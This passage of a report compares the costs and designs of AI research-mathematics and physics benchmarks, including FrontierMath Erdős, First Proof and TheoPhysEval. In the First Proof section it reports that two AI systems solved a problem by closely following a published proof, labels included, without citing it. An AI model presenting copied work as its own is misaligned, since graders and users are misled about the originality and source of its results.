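Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, which a verifier of this kind can't check. The collection therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards problems whose solution is a specific object or algorithm. Epoch AI warns that AI may be unusually good at such problems, in which case progress on them would overstate its mathematical ability.

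A verifier also can't confirm that no solution exists. If the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, or is too large for a computer to check, every model will fail however able it is. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the collection has no solution that a model could find. If each problem and its verifier cost $7,500, the reward for a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, the price per solvable problem would be:

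**$7,500 ÷ 0.9 = $8,333 to $7,500 ÷ 0.6 = $12,500**

Problems with no solution create a cost similar to that of wrong reference answers, but an audit can't find them, because identifying them would often mean solving them.

Verifiers can also be faulty. Epoch AI removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed for the verifier to check. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two others in July 2026 because the verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

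Epoch AI retires solved problems, so it doesn't give models percentage scores, and the collection is a poor tool for comparing them. But a solved problem can still be informative. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after two people got the first solution to one problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI found that three other model versions could also solve it at least some of the time.

### Cheap to write, expensive to run

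FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, avoids some of these limits by requiring complete proofs. Its 68 conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging these problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

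Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair question. A checking program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement and uses no unapproved assumptions. The same program works for all 68 problems, so they don't need separate verifiers.

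The set was cheap to write because volunteers and staff had already put 50 of its 68 statements into Lean for Formal Conjectures, a free library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. If he spent ten minutes on each of the 652 open problems and an hour on each new translation, the work would have taken about 127 hours. At $125 an hour, that would have cost about $15,800, which is less than the cost of testing one model once.

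The test budget for each problem was $300 and 72 hours of working time. For all 68 problems, that comes to about $20,000 per model. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Nearly every attempt used its full budget, so testing all five models probably cost about $100,000.

GPT-6 Astra's run cost more than planned. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the researchers calculated the run's cost using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers disallowed a third solution because it had cost $405. At the actual prices, the whole run cost about $37,000.

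Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, raised the number of solved problems to five, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of the successful attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
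| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, about 2% of the spending. Almost all the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 attempts at problems the model never solved. Commissioned sets have a similar cost in rejected drafts, but the commissioner pays it only once, whereas testing with unsolved problems means paying for failed attempts again with each new model.

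GPT-6 Astra probably has an advantage over the other models on problems 74 and 126, because it solved them every time it tried, ten times in all. If each model had only one try, a gap of two problems could be luck.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result in the release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and fully solved about 234. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. The first run of FrontierMath Erdős works out to about $10,000 per solution at the planned budget, within this range, but Bloom had deliberately picked harder problems than most.

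Published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can then drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest, but this would already have reduced the set from 68 problems to 51 in less than three months.

Requiring a proof in Lean also adds work that has little to do with finding the idea. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. A model with a good argument and $300 to spend could run out of money while translating the argument into Lean. Epoch AI chose not to use Lean for Open Problems partly for this reason.

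Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. If the translation leaves out a condition, a model can correctly prove the wrong thing. Epoch AI said at the launch that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was seeking more expert review of the 18 new statements.

### Proofs that experts have to read

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. The organizers know that each problem has a solution and roughly how hard the problem is. Models write ordinary mathematical proofs, and specialists read them.

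The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had ten problems. *First Proof* (2026) notes that producing such questions takes "substantial human effort". The organizers had no funding or formal grading and let anyone try the problems for a week. They soon found that some AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers chose its ten problems. Contributors had to supply a complete proof of at most eight pages, which another expert reviewed. They also tried their problems on several models through a service that stored no data. The organizers dropped two problems after this test because the answers followed too easily from published work. For this second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees.

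The contributors had done the research for their own purposes, so the organizers didn't have to pay for it. A problem in combinatorial topology had taken a few hours, but one in lattice theory had taken two mathematicians four to five months. If each had spent a quarter of their time on it for four months, commissioning that work at $125 an hour would cost $40,000. Contributors did have to agree not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

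Grading took most of the organized effort. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions, mostly during the two-day meeting at Harvard. The organizers gave each referee what they call modest research funding, without stating the amount. At $100 an hour, the meeting's cost would have been:

**30 referees × 16 hours × $100 = $48,000, or about $1,230 per solution**

The model fees for all four systems came to $9,116. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while three academic systems, which call a model many times and check its work, cost $1,014, $3,186 and $4,799. No system made substantial progress on one geometry problem, which cost $951 to attempt with one of the academic systems and $10 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

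At least one system solved seven of the ten problems with at most minor corrections. The referees also found faults that Lean would not have detected. Two systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by closely following a published proof, including its labels, without citing it. Lauren Williams, an organizer, told Scientific American that grading AI proofs was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

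In the third round, held in October 2026, the organizers allowed negative scores for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a bad proof for referees to read. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers again met for two days. The scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

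| System | Correct, out of 10 | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic, several models) | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean (academic) | 4 | not stated |
| Siege (Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 | not stated |
| Humanize (open-weight model) | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost $1,852 more, or $926 per extra problem. Siege left five problems blank, so the referees had 45 solutions to read. If each referee worked 16 hours at $100 an hour, grading GPT-6 Astra's ten answers would have cost about $10,700, roughly 300 times the cost of producing them.

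*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The organizers plan new problems for January 2027, so they will have to pay for selection and grading again.

Even easier proofs take a long time to grade. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI models grade university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading. At $100 an hour, that would cost over $100,000. An AI grader would be much cheaper, but the substitutes so far check less. *Continual Graph Memory* also ran its own system on the third round's problems and had a second model grade the output. The paper describes those grades as comparisons with the published answers, not reviews of the proofs.

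### Unpublished calculations with numerical answers

*TheoPhysEval*, the set of 50 theoretical physics problems, doesn't need experts to grade answers because a program can check every one. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were easy to check, difficult to guess and not available anywhere. Contributors could adapt a published calculation or supply an unpublished one from their notes.

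Many answers were originally formulas, which can be hard to compare because the same formula can be written in many ways. The organizers therefore added numerical values to the questions. For example, one specialist asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical particle, turn into light inside a material. The organizers specified the material's properties and two possible axion masses, and asked for the rate for each mass. Numerical answers removed the need for an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

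If each of the 50 problems took its contributor a full day, at about $1,000, writing the set would have cost $50,000. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for a total of $116, so the set was nearly saturated for the best model when the problems came out. It still separated weaker models, with Claude Opus 5.5 solving 46 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solving 27.

The organizers kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted the set to represent real research. If they had screened the drafts with GPT-6 Astra, they would have spent $50,000 and had one problem left. In that problem, the model has to work backward from a curve to the equation that produced it, and the solution depends on a loose reading of the question. Doubtful questions like this one tend to survive strict screening.

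The organizers at first thought the model had made errors in several more problems, but when the contributors looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched the model's. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the organizers accepted answers under each convention the models had used.

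### Questions that AI drafts and experts review

A commissioner who still wants questions with reference answers can have AI write the first drafts, as *KoBLEX* did for Korean law. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger example, IslamicTurathBench, which has 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. Its core team of three professors and one researcher selected passages from 35 books, and AI helped to draft candidate questions. The researcher filtered the candidates and controlled the Arabic wording. The team set the reference answers, and the professors reviewed the results.

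The paper doesn't give the cost or the working hours, but the possible saving can be estimated. At GPQA's half hour per question and $100 an hour, writing 3,465 questions by hand would cost about $173,000. If filtering and correcting AI drafts took ten minutes per accepted question, the work would cost about $58,000. But if the experts also had to reject ten drafts for each one they accepted, at two minutes per rejection, the total would return to half an hour per question and the saving would disappear.

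AI-drafted problems may also test the wrong things. When Chandra and colleagues asked AI agents for new physics problems, they found that the agents focused too much on details a person might find uninteresting. They did not measure this, but their experience suggests that experts should choose the topics, as the professors did when they selected the books.

Reviewers may also miss mistakes in a fluent draft that they would not have made themselves. A model that drafts questions from its own knowledge tends to produce questions it can already answer. Giving it a passage from a specialized book and testing the drafts on other developers' models both reduce this problem.

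Buyers should ask which parts of the questions experts wrote and which parts AI drafted. Gaben and colleagues call their questions "expert-written" and mention manual question authoring, but the process they describe includes AI-assisted drafting. A buyer who took the label literally and paid $50 per question for similar work could be paying for half an hour of expert writing that never took place.

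### Choosing a design

The number of models that a commissioner plans to test can matter more than the price of the questions. Suppose 68 commissioned research problems, each with an independent check, cost $2,000 apiece, or $136,000, and testing a model on them costs up to $3,400. A set like FrontierMath Erdős might cost $16,000 to assemble and $20,400 per model to run. The two cost the same after about seven models:

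**($136,000 − $16,000) ÷ ($20,400 − $3,400) ≈ 7**

A developer testing 20 versions of a model would save money by commissioning the questions, if they stay hard for long enough. An institute that wants to know whether two or three leading models can do original mathematics would do better with the open problems.

| Purpose | Suitable design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many models or versions on the same questions | Commissioned questions with short reference answers | Writing, plus checking for research-level questions |
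| See whether AI can do a specialist's everyday calculations | Unpublished calculations with numerical answers (*TheoPhysEval*) | Writing |
| Detect new discoveries of specific objects or algorithms | Unsolved problems with verifiers (FrontierMath: Open Problems) | Writing problems and verifiers |
| Detect new proofs without relying on human graders | Unsolved problems in Lean (FrontierMath Erdős) | Computing |
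| Judge whether AI proofs are correct, clear and properly credited | Unpublished results graded by experts (First Proof) | Checking |
| Cover a large body of existing knowledge | AI drafts reviewed by experts (IslamicTurathBench) | Checking |
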